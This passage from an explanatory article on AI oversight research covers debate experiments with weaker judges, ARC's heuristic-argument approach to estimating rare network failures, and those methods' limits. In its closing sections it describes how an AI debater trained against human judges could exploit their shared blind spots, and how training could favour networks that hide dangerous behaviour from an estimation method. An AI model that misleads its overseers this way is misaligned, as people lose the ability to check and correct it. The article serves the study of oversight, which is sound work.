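The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is not good evidence of a real effect. Judges who felt very confident after a debate were right more often than the others, which would be useful if a developer could do without the other judges' answers.

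In that experiment, weaker AI models didn't improve as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result on a different task. Its judges saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's view of the answer, and had to decide how much reward the answer deserved during training. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a judge might be poor at abandoning its own mistaken belief and still be useful for marking somebody else's work. The same paper describes a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate did best, but in all four games the overseer became less successful as the other system became stronger.

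Barnes would like future experiments to test whether judges reach the correct answer very reliably, instead of whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By her standard, 57.6 per cent is a poor result. Irving agrees that high standards matter, and thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect any obfuscated arguments.

### Estimating what nobody can prove

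The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has tried another way of weakening proof, hoping to avoid the loose guarantees of the compact proofs about small transformers. Suppose a simplified account of a network contains 10,000 errors, each of size 0.001 and equally likely to be positive or negative. A proof must allow for a total error of 10, because the errors could all have the same sign. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1.

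A heuristic argument uses the smaller figure until somebody gives a reason not to. Christiano and his co-authors call this the presumption of independence, which means estimating as though two quantities were unconnected unless you know of a connection, and revising the estimate when you learn of one.

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. Below that, primes are more common. If whether n is prime had nothing to do with whether n + 2 is, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. The estimate then changes as further facts come in:

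| Fact taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| If n is odd, so is n + 2 | 12,500 |
| Effect of divisibility by 3 | 9,370 |
| Effect of divisibility by 5 | 8,780 |
| The same for all larger primes | 8,250 |
| *Actual number* | *8,169* |

Every prime except 2 is odd, so if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of similar size. Taking divisibility by 3 into account lowers this estimate by a quarter, because a random number has a two-thirds chance of not being divisible by 3, but if n is a large prime, n + 2 has only a one-half chance.

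Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, yet this reasoning estimates their number to within about 1 per cent. The experts who doubted the Mertens conjecture used the same kind of argument when they assumed that Ingham's waves had no hidden relation to one another. But the table also shows that a true correction can make an estimate worse, as the first one did.

Heuristic arguments are attractive for AI because they might make it possible to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. A system that does something disastrous once in a billion conversations has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million tests. If researchers could estimate the failure rate from the network's internal structure, they wouldn't have to wait for a failure to happen.

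They are a long way from this. The 2022 paper listed properties that a good estimation method should have but offered no general method that has them. In February 2025 the Center asked a more basic question: does surprising behaviour always have an explanation short enough to use? It considered circuits that shuffle strings of bits. With 30-bit strings, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,000 of those inputs would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. A circuit in which none does would be a coincidence with a probability of roughly 1 in 10^445.

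The Center conjectures that every such circuit has some structure that explains the coincidence, and that a fast program could check a short description of that structure while wrongly accepting no more than 1 per cent of random circuits. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when the Center published it. If it is false, some networks may behave in very unusual ways for no reason that can be written down, and heuristic arguments would miss that behaviour.

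Later in 2025 the Center adopted a more practical test, estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks to practise on. The Center's researchers could explain networks with 10 and 32 parameters in detail, but had only a partial account of one with 432, which finds the second largest of ten numbers correctly about 95 per cent of the time. VGG16, the largest network in the verification competition, has 138 million parameters.

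### Where the right answers come from

The researchers can check their estimates of the 432-parameter network's accuracy, because that accuracy is formally defined and anybody can measure it by running the network on enough lists. The rate at which an assistant will deceive its users isn't formally defined. A heuristic argument could replace the proof, but somebody would still need to specify deception and say how likely each situation is, which brings back the problem of judging a specification.

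A check weaker than proof also gives less protection against an opponent. The presumption of independence treats unknown connections as absent. If training favoured networks that received reassuring estimates, it would favour those whose dangerous connections the method overlooks, just as the false Collatz proof got through because of a check that Lean's kernel didn't make.

Debate doesn't require a definition of deception, because a human judge decides what the word means. But it relies on people answering the smallest questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often the parts of a question in alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine that this kind of AI assistance would let people who do small paid tasks online evaluate new work in string theory.

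A panel of unreliable judges can reach a reliable majority verdict if their mistakes are independent. If each judge had a 57.6 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would do better. The verifier with the two graphs can reduce her risk to one in a million for the same reason, since each coin toss is independent. But people who share a blind spot will make the same mistake, and a debater trained against human judges will have learned where the blind spots are.

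One commenter objected to Brown-Cohen and Irving that if people tend to believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones, Alice can steer every debate towards a claim that people misjudge. Bob then loses whether he states the truth or predicts the judge's error. Irving called systematic bias "a big issue". He gave the example of safety research by AI systems, because many organisations plan to oversee that research with methods like debate, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. He and others are looking for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic bias, but he doesn't claim that prover–estimator debate does.
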